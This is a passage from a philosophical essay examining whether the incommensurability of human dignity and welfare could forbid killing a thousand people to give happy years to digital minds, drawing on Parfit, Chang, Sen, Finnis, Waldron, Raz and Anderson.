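If a loss is nominal whenever the gain is vastly larger, then any fixed loss eventually becomes nominal as the gain grows, and such cases show that a large enough gain would outweigh killing a thousand people. But a bad composer is bad by the standards of composing, and does not get worse when compared with a better scientist. Likewise, killing a thousand people is never a nominal loss by the standards of dignity, however large the gain. A defender of dignity can therefore accept all of these comparisons and still deny that any gain makes the killing better, though they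 still need a reason for denying it.

### Parfit's continuum argument

A relation between two options is persistent if it still holds however large one side becomes. Philosophers have mostly discussed persistence in connection with a population puzzle that Parfit made famous.

Parfit's continuum argument starts with a world, A, in which many people all have a very high quality of life. Its premise is that a large enough increase in the number of people whose lives are worth living can always outweigh a slight loss in everyone's quality of life. So world B, where everyone is slightly worse off, is better than A if its population is large enough. World C is better than B for the same reason, and the series continues down to Z, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A. Applying the same reasoning along the whole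 series leads to the conclusion that Z is better than A.

Parfit calls this result the Repugnant Conclusion. He once suggested that the only good things in Z might be muzak and potatoes, though he later thought it clearer to imagine beings with much simpler minds than ours. A similar argument applies within a single life. If living much longer could always make up for a slightly lower quality of life, then an enormously long life with only a baby's pleasures would be better than the best possible adult life.

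Chang replies that at some point in the series, the next world is on a par with the one before it rather than better. Not every step is then an improvement, so the argument no longer shows that Z is better than A. And since parity is not transitive, Z can even be worse than A.

The reply works only if the parity persists however many people are added to the larger world. Suppose that world P has 1,000 people with excellent lives, that world Q has 2,000 people with very slightly less excellent lives, and that the two are on a par. If 20,000 people, or 20 million, would make Q better than P, a defender of the continuum argument can use that version of Q and continue the series down towards Z. Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz made this point, and Chang accepts it.

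A single break in the series would not be enough either. If P and Q were the only neighbours on a par, P would be better than A, and Z would be better than Q. Anyone who thinks A is better than Z would then have to say that P is better than Q, so the two could not be on a par. The series must therefore contain a zone with more than one break.

Rabinowicz (2021), in *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*, calls persistent parity "highly atypical", though he thinks it can be explained. Someone who relies on parity to protect the thousand people at every value of *w* also needs it to persist, and so needs their own explanation of why it would.

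### Imprecise lexicality

Parfit himself replies by appealing to imprecise equality, his later name for rough equality. He holds that every extra life worth living adds value and that this added value never diminishes. He also holds that enough lives of very high quality are better than any number of much poorer lives. On a single numerical scale these claims contradict each other, because the total value of the poorer lives would have to both grow without limit and stay below a limit. Parfit concludes that such values have no positions on a numerical scale.

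He also has to explain how one quality of life can be lexically better than another when a series of tiny steps connects them. He imagines a series that runs from adults to people who stop developing at the age of 12, then at 11, and so on down to babies. The best lives at each step need not be lexically better than the best lives at the next, yet the best adult lives can still be lexically better than the lives of the babies. Neighbouring worlds in such a series may be imprecisely equally good, and imprecise equality, like parity, is not transitive.

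Parfit says that a larger world with a slightly lower quality of life would "at most" be imprecisely equal to its neighbour, so he too relies on persistence. He admits that some of the claims he needs are not plausible on their own, but argues that they are less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

Chang objects that if imprecise equality is a kind of equality, a large enough improvement to one of two imprecisely equal worlds should make it better. Suppose Q, R and S are the worlds in the zone of imprecise equality, T is the first world beyond it, and P is lexically better than T and every world after it. If we enlarge Q, R and S until each is better than the world before it, then S is better than P. Since P is better than T however many people T contains, so is S. But people in T are only slightly worse off than people in S, and imprecise equality was meant to avoid a sharp boundary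 like this.

Parfit can answer that no increase in numbers would make Q better than P. This answer saves his view, but it means imprecise equality behaves very differently from ordinary equality. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, had already argued that imprecise equality is not a kind of equality, and that Parfit should accept parity as a fourth relation.

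Her other objection is that some continuum arguments fail even though nothing in them is lexically better than anything else. In her example, there are at first 1,000 people with upper-class lives. Each step lowers everyone's quality of life slightly and adds one person, until there are 1,050 people with lower-class lives. Each step may look like an improvement, yet the last world seems worse than the first. It does not seem lexically worse, since an enormous number of lower-class lives might well be better than 1,000 upper-class ones. This is a good objection to lexicality as a general answer to continuum arguments. It is less of a problem for someone who only wants to protect dignity, because they can hold that dignity is lexically superior to welfare without saying the same about upper-class lives.

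Even if Parfit's view survives these objections, it does not show that rough equality protects dignity. On his view, the lexical claim makes A better than Z, and the zone of imprecise equality only removes the sharp boundary. Someone who says only that the killing and the refusal are roughly equal has left out the lexical claim, which is the part of Parfit's view that would protect dignity.

### Compensation

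Chang's main argument for her own reply is that it keeps what she calls Compensation, the principle that a large enough gain in quantity can make up for a small loss in quality. If a cook runs out of vanilla and adds orange essence to a cake instead, the cake may be neither better than one made with vanilla nor exactly as good, but the orange has made up for the missing vanilla.

She represents a world by two numbers, quality of life and population. World (99, 1000) is worse than world (100, 1000), since everyone in it is slightly worse off. Adding people should be able to make up for that. If "better", "worse" and "equally good" were the only relations, adding people could do so only by making the larger world better than the original or equally good. Suppose (99, 1500) is as good as (100, 1000). Then (99, 1501) is better, and the series towards Z has begun. But if (99, 1500) and (99, 1501)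 are both on a par with (100, 1000), the extra people make up for the loss of quality without starting the series.

Chang uses "make up for" in a fairly weak sense, in which a gain compensates for a loss if the result is comparable with the original and not worse. Many people who find the continuum argument persuasive believe something stronger, that enough extra lives would make the world better. Chang thinks this stronger principle is false, but keeping the weaker one will not impress them much.

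A defender of dignity has reason to deny that happiness can compensate for killing people, even in the weak sense. Killing the thousand for one happy minute is worse than refusing. If a larger gain puts the killing on a par with refusing, the gain has compensated for the killing in Chang's sense. Parity is consistent with Kant's claim that persons have no equivalent, since the two options are not equally good. But it implies that enough happiness makes up for killing people, which anyone who thinks persons are irreplaceable also has reason to reject.

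### Does parity persist for dignity?

Chang explains persistence by saying that values come in "neighbourhoods", which are different ways of being significant. If two neighbourhoods are on a par, everything in one is on a par with everything in the other. She suggests that extremely large numbers of lower-class lives might be on a par with vast numbers of lives at subsistence. Adding people at subsistence, even up to a googol (10^100), keeps the world in the same neighbourhood, so the comparison doesn't change.

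Other neighbourhoods depend mainly on quality. Chang compares 65 years of excruciating torture with 70 years of slightly less excruciating torture. Either would leave the victim with no prospect of a normal life, and she thinks the two are on a par in painfulness. Once the victim's life is ruined, she says, more years of pain do not change how the experiences compare, because the ruin "swamps" the extra quantity.

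In one way, persistence is easier to believe in the case of dignity. Chang has to say that a googol of people at subsistence would not be better than a far smaller population living very slightly above it. Killing people and making digital minds happy differ much more in kind than those two populations do, so it is less surprising if no amount of happiness in digital minds can outweigh the killing.

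But swamping is implausible for digital happiness. Suppose 120 million happy mind-years were already enough to swamp any further increase. Then giving digital minds another 120 million happy years would not make the world better, even if it made nobody worse off. A torturer who has ruined someone's life cannot ruin it again, whereas each additional digital mind has its own life to enjoy. Chang accepts a similar result for humans, that a world with a billion people at subsistence is on a par with one that has 100,000 more. Yet part of her case for persistence assumes that adding good lives to a world makes it better, which is not obviously consistent with that result.

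Swamping also covers only increases in quantity. Chang allows that relieving the torture slightly would make it less bad, even though shortening it would not. Digital welfare can also grow in quality, since a higher *w* may mean happier years rather than more years. Her account gives no reason why parity should survive every such improvement.

Parity can persist as the reward grows only if the reward matters up to some point and then stops mattering, and nothing in the idea of dignity explains why it would. A defender of dignity might argue that by killing, the official treats a thousand people as replaceable whatever the size of the reward, so perhaps the size is irrelevant. If so, the killing must compare with refusing in the same way at every size. The killing is clearly worse when the reward is one happy minute, so it would always be worse, and never on a par.

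### Weights with no upper limit

Rabinowicz treats persistent parity as a disagreement that remains permissible however many people the larger world contains. This explanation does not depend on neighbourhoods. In the model of dignity, we can get persistent parity by removing the upper limit on the weights, so that any weight of 100 or more is reasonable. The table shows how accepting the trade compares with refusing it.

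| Welfare gain | Weights from 100 to 10,000 | Any weight of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Worse | Worse |
| 5,000 | On a par | On a par |
| 10,001 | Better | On a par |
| 1 billion | Better | On a par |

If the weight on dignity has no upper limit, no finite gain makes the trade better on every weight, because refusing is always better on some higher weight. The trade therefore never becomes required. But accepting it is still best on some weights whenever the gain exceeds 100, so comparing the values gives no basis for forbidding an official to kill the thousand for a large enough gain.

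The model protects dignity less than the table suggests. Each reasonable person gives dignity some finite weight, so each would prefer the killing if the gain were large enough. Parity persists only because, for any gain, some reasonable person gives dignity enough weight to oppose the killing.

The disagreement also becomes more one-sided as the gain grows. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) argue that some worlds in Parfit's series are only "almost better" than the ones before them, a relation that is also not transitive. In their sense, which differs from Carlson's, one option is almost better than another if nearly all permissible preferences favour it. If we assign a probability to each range of finite weights, the probability that a weight favours the killing approaches 100% as the gain grows. The killing therefore becomes almost better, though never better. A defender could avoid this by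 allowing some people to give dignity an infinite weight. Those people would refuse the killing at every gain, but the others would still be permitted to prefer it.

Chang has a different worry about Rabinowicz's explanation. To make parity persist, Rabinowicz has to allow such a wide range of weightings that clearly better options may come out as merely on a par with worse ones. For example, if the weight of dignity has no limit, a million happy centuries are not better than sparing one citizen the slight of being addressed by number. We could reserve unlimited weights for grave losses such as killing, but we would then have to say where grave losses begin.

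Raising the upper limit on reasonable weights can stop the killing from being required, but only raising the lower limit can make it worse than refusing. If the lowest reasonable weight were a million, the killing would be worse than refusing at a gain of 999,999 but on a par with refusing at a gain of two million. The same happens with any finite lower limit. The killing is worse at every finite gain only if no finite weight is reasonable, and a view on which every reasonable weight is infinite gives dignity lexical priority over welfare.

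## When neither option is better, is the trade forbidden or only optional?

Suppose killing the thousand people is incommensurable with refusing to kill them, however large the gain. Killing them is then never required on the ground that it is better, but it may still be permitted. To find out whether it is, we need a rule of choice, which determines which options a person may choose given how they compare.

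### Three rules of choice

The most familiar rule is optimization, which justifies an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative. Neither killing the thousand nor refusing to is better than the other, and they are not equally good, so optimization justifies neither.

An official who can justify neither course will presumably do nothing. Here that spares the thousand, but only because of how the energy supply works. If an automatic system were going to divert the energy at midnight unless the official stopped it, doing nothing would let the thousand die. Saying that every unjustified choice is wrong doesn't help either, because the official would then face a moral dilemma in which killing the thousand and sparing them are both wrong.

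Optimization also fails to rule out plainly bad options. Suppose the official could kill the thousand and let the energy go to waste. This is worse than either of the other two options, but optimization justifies none of the three, since none is at least as good as both of the others. The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, defends a weaker rule. He calls an option maximal if no alternative is better than it, and his rule, maximization, permits any maximal option. It does not require anyone to produce the largest total of anything. Refusing is maximal and so is killing for the gain, but killing and wasting the energy is not.

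Sen illustrates the difference with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks. On his reading, the donkey could not work out which haystack was better and would not eat until it had found the best one. Either haystack was clearly better than starving, so the donkey should have eaten from one of them.

In Sen's main example, terrorists have threatened to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and also to kill a thousand people somewhere else. A man called Ashraf can prevent one of these but not both. Sen thinks Ashraf may reason as carefully as anyone could and still find neither outcome at least as good as the other. It would then be "quite acceptable, and yet not obligatory" for him to save the city and let the thousand people die. It would be equally acceptable to save the people.

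Unlike Ashraf, the official would be killing someone. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) allows a person's preferences to depend on how an outcome comes about and who brings it about, so an official could count "I would be the killer" as a further point against killing. If that point makes the killing worse than refusing at every value of *w*, maximization forbids it, but then the two options are not incommensurable. If they are still incommensurable, maximization permits the killing.

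Some philosophers think Sen's rule is too easy to satisfy. Jitendranath argues in *Optimization and Beyond* that someone who cannot optimize because their ranking of the options has gaps cannot make a rationally justified choice. Chang takes a position between the two, which she calls comparativism. She holds that a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, such as "better", "equally good" or "on a par". Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, explains that nobody has to make the comparison before choosing, but there has to be a fact about how the options compare. If killing and refusing are incomparable, there is no such fact and neither choice is justified, but if they are on a par, the official may be justified in choosing either.

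Comparativism can allow dignity to take priority over welfare. Chang counts rights and duties among the things that can matter in a choice, and she allows one reason to defeat another by trumping or silencing it as well as by outweighing it. A comparativist could therefore hold that the thousand people's right to life silences the digital minds' claim to more happiness, which would make refusing the only justified choice. But there would then be more reason to refuse than to kill, so the options would no longer be incommensurable in the respect that matters.

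| Rule | If killing and refusing are incomparable | If they are on a par |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Neither is justified | Neither is justified |
| Maximization | Both are permitted | Both are permitted |
| Comparativism | Neither is justified | Both are permitted |

Every cell gives killing and refusing the same status because incommensurability, incomparability and parity are symmetric: if one option stands in any of these relations to another, the second stands in the same relation to the first. A rule that depends only on how the two options compare therefore cannot forbid one and permit the other. Under maximization, an official who refuses can reply that refusing was not the worse option, but an official who kills the thousand can say the same about killing. A prohibition on killing needs a further premise that distinguishes the two options in some other way.

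### Is "not worse" good enough for an official?

Raz, much like Sen, thinks that a chooser can use reason to exclude any option that is worse than another, but must choose among the rest by will. This seems right for someone choosing between careers in law and music, who will bear the consequences, but it is harder to accept when an official decides by an act of will whether a thousand other people live.

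Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability*, argues that "it was not worse" only partly justifies a choice, because it would have justified the opposite choice equally well. Someone who wants a snack can pick either of two cheeses, since both will satisfy their hunger. A judge facing two valid but incomparable claims of justice cannot be so indifferent, because it matters a great deal which claim succeeds. Parity would not help the judge. Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, points out that if the claims are on a par, the reasons for the chosen one still do not outweigh the reasons for the other.

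Boot's main example is a health service that can treat only 500 of 1,000 patients. Half are seriously ill and would each gain one year of healthy life from treatment. The other half are less ill and would each gain two. Treating the less ill produces 1,000 healthy years instead of 500, but it neglects the people in greatest need. Boot thinks neither policy is better, and that this would still be true if the less ill gained four years each. In a study by the health economist Erik Nord, the weight people gave to helping the worst off, relative to total benefit, varied by a factor of 70. Boot takes this as evidence that there is no correct weight for an official to apply, though he accepts that disagreement alone does not prove it.

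Boot's complaint that an official has failed to give the full justification that public decisions require applies whether the official kills the thousand or refuses. Either choice leaves what Boot calls an "ethical deficit", because the official has acted against reasons that nothing outweighed. If the official refuses, the digital minds go without 120,000 happy years, and the official cannot tell them that the thousand lives counted for more.

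When neither option is better, a fair procedure might decide between them, as *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* (2024) proposes for scarce medical resources. Boot doubts this, because tossing a coin leaves an important claim to chance and a majority vote can let a large group defeat a small one with an equally good claim. A vote would be especially awkward in the official's case, because digital minds who could vote could copy themselves until they had a majority, and if they couldn't vote, the result would be equally predictable. In any case, a procedure for choosing between two permissible options can select the killing.

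### Who has to justify what?

A defender of dignity might add a premise that many people accept: someone who inflicts a serious harm must be able to justify it, while someone who declines to inflict it need not justify declining. If this is right, incommensurability makes the trade forbidden, because no one can justify the harm by showing that the trade is better.

1. It is wrong to inflict a grave harm on people without their consent unless the good that results outweighs the harm.
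2. If killing the thousand is incommensurable with refusing, the gain to the digital minds does not outweigh the harm.
3. So if the two are incommensurable, killing the thousand is wrong.

The argument is valid, and it explains why incommensurability would matter to the thousand. In the earlier model with weights from 100 to 10,000, killing the thousand was on a par with refusing when *w* was between about 1.2 and 84. On maximization, the official may kill them once *w* reaches 1.2, but with the burden of justification, the official may not do so until *w* passes 84, or ever if the incommensurability is persistent. The argument also avoids protecting people's holidays, since a large enough gain in welfare can outweigh a loss of mere comforts.

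The argument's weak point is that it requires a justification for killing but not for refusing. Someone speaking for the digital minds could propose a parallel premise, that it is wrong to withhold an enormous benefit from others unless the harm done in providing it outweighs the benefit. If killing and refusing are incommensurable, the harm does not outweigh the benefit, so refusing is wrong as well. With both premises, the official faces a moral dilemma again. To conclude that only killing is forbidden, a defender of dignity has to accept the premise about harming and reject the one about withholding benefits.

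The usual reason for doing so is that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Most of us think killing a stranger needs a far better excuse than not giving money that would have saved one. The official's example also favours this distinction, because refusing does not harm the digital minds or leave them in need. Their claim to help is weaker than a starving person's, even if much more happiness is at stake.

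The distinction is less helpful when the official cuts off energy that the thousand need to live. If the energy belongs to them, the official is taking it away and must justify that. But if the state has been supplying it as a benefit, the official may only be ceasing to help, and would then have no special burden of justification. Whether the thousand may be left to die would therefore depend on who owned the energy, which is a strange thing for human dignity to depend on.

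The burden can even fall on those who want to save human lives. If the digital minds own the energy and are using it for extra happy years, the official who takes it to save a thousand people imposes a loss on the digital minds without their consent. If that loss is a grave harm and is incommensurable with the thousand deaths, the official is not permitted to take the energy, even if the thousand will die without it.

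The burden of justification protects whoever would lose by the official's action, and this need not be the party whose dignity is at stake. A defender of dignity will reply that losing extra happiness, however much, is never a grave harm in the relevant sense, while losing one's life always is. That may be right, but it ranks the loss of life as more serious than any loss of happiness, and incommensurability provides no basis for that ranking.

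### Finnis on choosing against a basic good

The natural law philosopher John Finnis combines incommensurability with a prohibition in another way. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), he lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He thinks none of them is objectively more important than the others, and that adding them up makes no more sense than adding the size of a page to the number six.

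He does not infer that people may choose between them however they like. One of his requirements of practical reasonableness is that nobody should choose an act that in itself does nothing but damage or impede a basic good, even if the act has very good consequences. An official who kills the thousand to free their energy chooses directly against the good of life, so the killing is wrong at every value of *w*.

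Incommensurability supports this conclusion by ruling out the natural defence of the killing, which is that it brings about a greater good than it destroys. If basic goods have no common measure, that defence cannot be true. Considered apart from its consequences, the act is an attack on a thousand lives. The official who refuses needs no such defence, because that official accepts that the digital minds will have fewer happy years but does not aim to stop them from being happy.

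So on Finnis's view, killing differs from refusing because of what the official intends. This explains the asymmetry, but it also limits what the norm forbids. When the official cuts off the energy, the plan would work just as well if the thousand somehow survived, so their deaths are a foreseen side effect, not the means of obtaining the energy. Finnis judges side effects by other requirements, including fairness, which would also have to take into account what the digital minds can fairly claim. His norm clearly forbids killing the thousand, but it may allow the official to cut off their energy even though they would die.

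Finnis also needs a separate argument that intentionally destroying a basic good is unreasonable in itself, because the claim that goods cannot be added does not show this. Someone could agree that life and knowledge have no common measure and conclude, like Sen, that a person may act for the sake of either. If goods cannot be added, we cannot calculate whether the killing does more good or more harm.

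### Real and fake incommensurability

People often say that dignity and welfare are incommensurable, then say that nobody may trade one for the other, without mentioning a premise about harm or intention. They may have such a premise in mind, or they may be ranking dignity above welfare and calling that ranking incommensurability.

In *Fake Incommensurability*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1994) examines a deliberate version of this in reply to the constitutional scholar Frederick Schauer. Schauer suggested that a legal system might adopt a view about whether values are commensurable because of the consequences of adopting it, whether or not the view is true. Waldron gives the example of free speech. We might be fairly sure that the values behind free speech are of the same kind as economic efficiency and social progress, but still decide to treat them as quite different and give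 free speech absolute priority. Waldron agrees that this can make sense, because the best procedure for an institution may not be the one a perfect reasoner would use.

If dignity has absolute priority over welfare, the two are comparable in practice, since dignity always prevails when they conflict. We can test whether someone believes the two are incommensurable or is tacitly giving dignity priority by asking what they would say about an official who trades dignity for welfare. If the two are incommensurable and no further premise applies, the official has done nothing wrong, so someone who condemns the official without relying on a further premise thinks that dignity comes first.

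There can be good institutional reasons for such a rule. Officials may exaggerate the benefits of killing people, and companies that own digital minds may encourage them to. Suppose only one in every hundred proposals to kill a thousand people would produce the promised gain, the others would achieve nothing, and the official cannot tell which is which. Carrying out all hundred would destroy 4 million good years of human life, at forty years per person, and produce 120,000 × *w*. A complete ban therefore does more good than approving every proposal as long as *w* is below about 33.

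When *w* is higher than that, the ban reduces welfare overall. Supporters could answer that bigger promises are less credible, but this works only if the chance of success falls at least as fast as the promised gain rises. A priority rule adopted for its consequences is justified only where it produces them, so a defender who wants the rule to hold at every value of *w* has to justify the priority on grounds other than its consequences.

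Some writers think that a gap in the ranking and a hidden ranking are not the only possibilities. *Incomparable values in adjudication* criticizes Waldron for assuming that different values can be related only by ordering them. *Comparison Excluding Commitments* distinguishes cases that lack a suitable metric from cases in which a commitment excludes the comparison. A person with such a commitment has what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. This could distinguish refusing the trade from accepting it, even if dignity is not ranked above welfare.

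### Two permitted steps that leave people worse off

Maximization has a further problem when the official has to choose more than once. Death is irreversible, so the example needs a loss that a later decision can reverse. Suppose a government can take away the energy supply that guarantees humans an independent life, so that they survive only on what others choose to give them. They would lose dignity as well as welfare. The government can later restore the supply, but the upheaval would reduce human welfare by one unit.

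| Situation | Human welfare | Digital welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A: humans have a secure supply | 100 | 50 |
| B: the government has diverted the supply | 40 | 1,000 |
| A−: the government has restored the supply | 99 | 50 |

Suppose A and B are incommensurable. A single unit of human welfare should not settle so difficult a comparison, so B and A− are incommensurable too. Maximization then permits the government to move from A to B and later, before anyone has benefited from the change, from B to A−. Humans end up with less than they started with, and digital minds gain nothing. If the government could have chosen among all three situations at once, maximization would have forbidden A−, because A is better.

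The government could also repeat the process. Fifty rounds would reduce human welfare from 100 to 50 if B remained incommensurable with each worse version of A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for someone who switches back and forth between careers in music and law, each time accepting a slightly worse position than before.

One response is to accept the result. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* argues that a person who makes such a sequence of choices need not be less rational than one who does not. Suppose the government is at fault for moving from A to B and then to A−, but would not have been if it had stayed in B. Then the fault must lie in choosing A− over B. Now suppose a second government could have had a slightly better version of B, in which digital minds have 1,001 units, but chooses A− and then moves to B. It too has ended up with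 something worse than it could have had, so its fault must lie in choosing B over A−.

Both governments made their last choice between A− and B, so nothing about those two situations can make A− the worse choice for one government and B the worse choice for the other. The difference would have to come from options that are no longer available, and the article argues that taking these into account is a form of the sunk cost fallacy. It concludes that neither government is less rational for having switched.

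That conclusion applies only when nothing matters except the values of the options. A government might still wrong people by taking their supply away or by experimenting with it repeatedly, but a defender of dignity who objects on those grounds is relying on a moral constraint, not on incommensurability.

Broome thinks that past choices matter. In his view, someone who chooses law over music has also chosen law over any less successful career in music. If such a career becomes available later, they have already decided against it and should stay in law. They may switch only if they repudiate the earlier choice. Ending up worse off is not irrational in itself, but it would be puzzling to endorse both decisions at the same time.

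This rules out less than it might seem to in the government's case. A new government that restores the energy supply will probably be glad to repudiate its predecessor's decision to divert it, and the next government may repudiate the restoration. Human welfare falls every time, but no government endorses both decisions at once, so none is in the puzzling condition that Broome describes.

Nien-hê Hsieh argues that the reasons for choosing an option often count against abandoning it. A musical career succeeds only if the musician keeps at it, and someone who constantly switches between music and law has neither career. People may also come to value a career more highly after choosing it. Broome accepts that choices sometimes create value in this way, but doubts that they always do.

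Hsieh's reply works well for careers, but less well for energy. A digital mind can enjoy an extra year whether or not it gets another. And if the government came to value B more after choosing it, it would have a reason to keep depriving humans of a secure supply. It would be odd if taking away someone's independence made it more reasonable not to restore it.

Chang's reply depends on a distinction between two kinds of reasons. "Given" reasons come from the facts about our options, and "will-based" reasons are ones we create by committing to an option. When given reasons leave two options on a par, a person can commit to one of them, which gives them a new reason to stick with it. A government that has committed to B therefore has a reason not to move to A−, even though the given reasons leave B and A− on a par.

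This prevents the loss, and it is more attractive as an account of how people make their own lives than as an account of government. A government could create a reason to keep humans dependent just by committing itself to the digital minds. Those humans had no part in that commitment and may have no reason to regard it as binding on them.

All of these replies allow the government to move from A to B and stay there. They concern only what it may do after that move. Either a rule against ever leaving A or a rule against ever leaving B would prevent the pointless loss.

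## Refusing to weigh: Raz and Anderson on goods that are not for exchange

Joseph Raz and Elizabeth Anderson have both argued that refusing to compare certain goods is part of valuing them. An official who asks how a thousand deaths compare with 120,000 happy years may already have gone wrong, because someone who cared properly about the thousand people would arguably refuse to make the comparison. Raz also developed a general account of how one reason can defeat another without outweighing it, and that account may be more useful to a defender of dignity.

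### A month away from one's spouse

Raz expects most people to be indignant if someone offers them a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month, a reaction that psychologists have since studied in experiments. Yet many people accept a better-paid job that takes them away from those they love, and hardly anyone finds the offer insulting. So people must be indignant about more than the loss of company.

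Raz argues that social conventions give some acts symbolic significance. Companionship and work are both parts of a life, and people may reasonably balance them in different ways, but taking cash to stay away from a companion signifies that companionship has a price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz locates the symbolic significance in the judgment that companionship and money are incommensurable. Only people who make that judgment are capable of companionship, so the judgment is part of what companionship is. Philosophers call this kind of incommensurability "constitutive".

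In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, Chang (2001) extends the contrast between direct and indirect exchanges to matters of life and death. Many people would not accept any amount of cash to let someone die, but they would spend only a limited amount to save a sailor trapped in a sunken submarine. Most would refuse a lump sum to be exposed to a carcinogen, though many accept higher wages for a job with the same exposure.

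Raz denies that companionship is worth more than any sum of money. If it were, people who gave it up for money would be acting against reason, and he thinks they are not. He compares them to people who neglect a musical talent to pursue other goals, and whose lives are poorer in some ways and richer in others. In Raz's view, people who say that money matters more to them than friends make no mistake and do nothing wrong, but they cannot have friends.

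### Is friendship just much better than money?

Chang doubts that friends have to believe in incommensurability. If someone offered you a dollar to end a friendship, you would surely think the friendship was worth more, and it would be absurd if that thought disqualified you as a friend. And if you had never considered whether friendship and money are comparable until a philosopher asked you, your answer could hardly determine whether your past friendships were real.

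She also objects that incomparability is symmetric, so believing in it cannot show a higher regard for friendship than for money. Someone who thinks a limerick is incomparable with elevator music is not complimenting the limerick. People do call a pianist's performance "incomparable" as a compliment, but they mean it is far better than other performances, which is a comparison.

Raz argues against reading the refusal as a judgment that friendship is far better. If people believed that, they should be glad to buy friends, yet they are as unwilling to buy friends as to sell them. Raz mentions a possible reply, that people may rank avoiding any exchange of friendship for cash first, having the friendship second and having the money third. He accepts that this ranking fits people's choices but doubts that it reflects how they value friendship. Chang finds his reasons for doubt unconvincing and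 suggests that people may be unwilling to buy friends only because nobody can. A lonely yacht owner who could give God the yacht in return for a shared history with a friend should accept the trade and probably would.

She herself suggests that a close friendship is "emphatically better" than a million dollars, meaning that it would still be better however many dollars we added. This claim is weaker than lexical priority, on which any friendship would outrank any sum, because it is only about particular friendships. A stilted acquaintance with the local butcher, for example, may well be worth less than a million dollars.

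If she is right, someone who indignantly refuses to kill the thousand may have compared the options after all and found refusing better at every value of *w*. We cannot tell from indignation alone whether a person has ranked two things or declined to rank them. But only a ranking explains why people are indignant at killing a thousand people for a large gain, while nobody is indignant when an official turns down the gain to spare them.

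The most important objection for dignity is that Raz's incommensurability depends on taking part in a social practice. Friendship and money may be incommensurable for you and comparable for me, and neither of us is wrong from any neutral standpoint. Chang calls this a "mere shadow" of incomparability as philosophers usually understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a partial defence. If choosing money over companionship is not against reason, there is no general way to settle the conflict between them, and the answer depends on which practice a person has chosen.

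That defence works for marriage, which people are free to decline. It is less reassuring when the practice is treating humans as irreplaceable, because an official who had never joined it would make no mistake by selling a thousand lives. A defender of dignity who insists that everyone must join needs a reason that applies to outsiders, and that reason would protect the thousand whether or not anyone believed in incommensurability.

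### Anderson on status and weight

Anderson holds that to call something good is, roughly, to say that it is rational to value it, and that people value things in different ways, such as with love, respect or awe. On her view, a painting's beauty consists in its being rational to admire. She treats comparisons the same way. If comparing the overall values of two goods would serve no practical purpose, the statement that one is better is neither true nor false, and the goods are incommensurable. This account does not depend on membership of a practice.

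Anderson's view is not, strictly, incommensurability as defined earlier. If two goods are incommensurable, it is false that either is better, whereas on her view the claim that one is better is neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests calling her view "constitutive indeterminacy".

Anderson describes three ways a comparison can be pointless. It may be boring or foolish, like a ranking of every work of art ever made. It may spoil a choice better left to mood, such as how to spend a free Sunday afternoon. Or the two goods may play such different roles in our thinking that comparing them makes no sense. She imagines someone who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Most people in that position would ask what they owe each person, not which is more valuable overall. They love a mother and a friend in different ways, not just to different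 degrees. Anderson concludes that valuing such goods means giving them "a status, not a weight", and that moral principles require us to give each its due rather than to produce as much value as possible.

This is close to Kant's contrast between dignity and price. It changes the question from whether a thousand lives are worth more than 120,000 × *w* to what the official owes the thousand people and the digital minds.

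Chang replies that comparisons can be unavoidable in practice even when they seem pointless in the abstract. A charity that can pay for a performance of a Bach concerto or an exhibition of a Picasso nude, but not both, has a reason to ask which work has more artistic merit, even if artistic merit is only one of the things that matter. If any two goods might be at stake in some such choice, no goods are incommensurable by Anderson's test. The official faces this kind of choice, since there is only one supply of energy.

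Chang also thinks that Anderson sets too demanding a standard for comparison. We can rank two goods without a common unit and without committing ourselves to producing as much value as possible. So even if persons have a status and happiness has a weight, the two may still be comparable.

Anderson could answer that choosing between two goods does not require comparing their overall values. Someone who gives up a friendship to save their mother can explain the choice by saying what children owe their parents. The official could similarly say that everyone owes it to the thousand people not to kill them, while nobody owes the digital minds extra happiness if providing it requires those killings. But this explanation has to be true as well as coherent. If the official does owe the digital minds something, the two obligations conflict, and the official still has to compare their importance, though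 not amounts of value.

### From money to happiness

"Money" in these examples stands for what Chang calls mere market goods, such as a new car or a luxury cruise. A million dollars is worth far more when it would pay for a life-saving operation on your mother. If the money offered for a month away from your spouse would pay for that operation, the offer would hardly be insulting, and your spouse might be appalled by your refusal.

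The happiness of digital minds is how well their lives go, so it is not a mere market good either. A convention against selling people for cash therefore does not automatically cover killing them to make others happy, and a defender of dignity would have to show that it should.

Suppose it does. On Raz's account, an official who takes part in the practice of treating humans as beyond price cannot kill the thousand for the gain and remain a participant. The size of the gain makes no difference, just as making a bribe larger doesn't stop it from being a bribe. An official outside the practice is free to kill them or not. Even participants might be free to cut off the thousand people's energy, if they saw this as limiting what to spend on keeping people alive, as in the case of the trapped sailor.

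Anderson's account applies to anyone who can respond to reasons. The killing cannot be required on the ground that it is better, because the claim that it is better has no truth value here. It is forbidden if it is incompatible with giving the thousand their due. In both accounts, however, a norm about how to treat people forbids the killing. Refusing to compare only removes an argument for breaking that norm. Raz's account of how a norm can make a gain irrelevant would help here.

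### How one reason excludes another

Ann has promised to help Ben move house today. She then gets a chance to attend an early screening of a documentary she is very keen to see. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, uses this example to explain Raz's theory, which has four steps.

1. Ann has ordinary reasons for and against helping Ben, which Raz calls first-order reasons. Her curiosity about the film is one of them.
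2. Her promise adds a first-order reason to help, namely that she promised.
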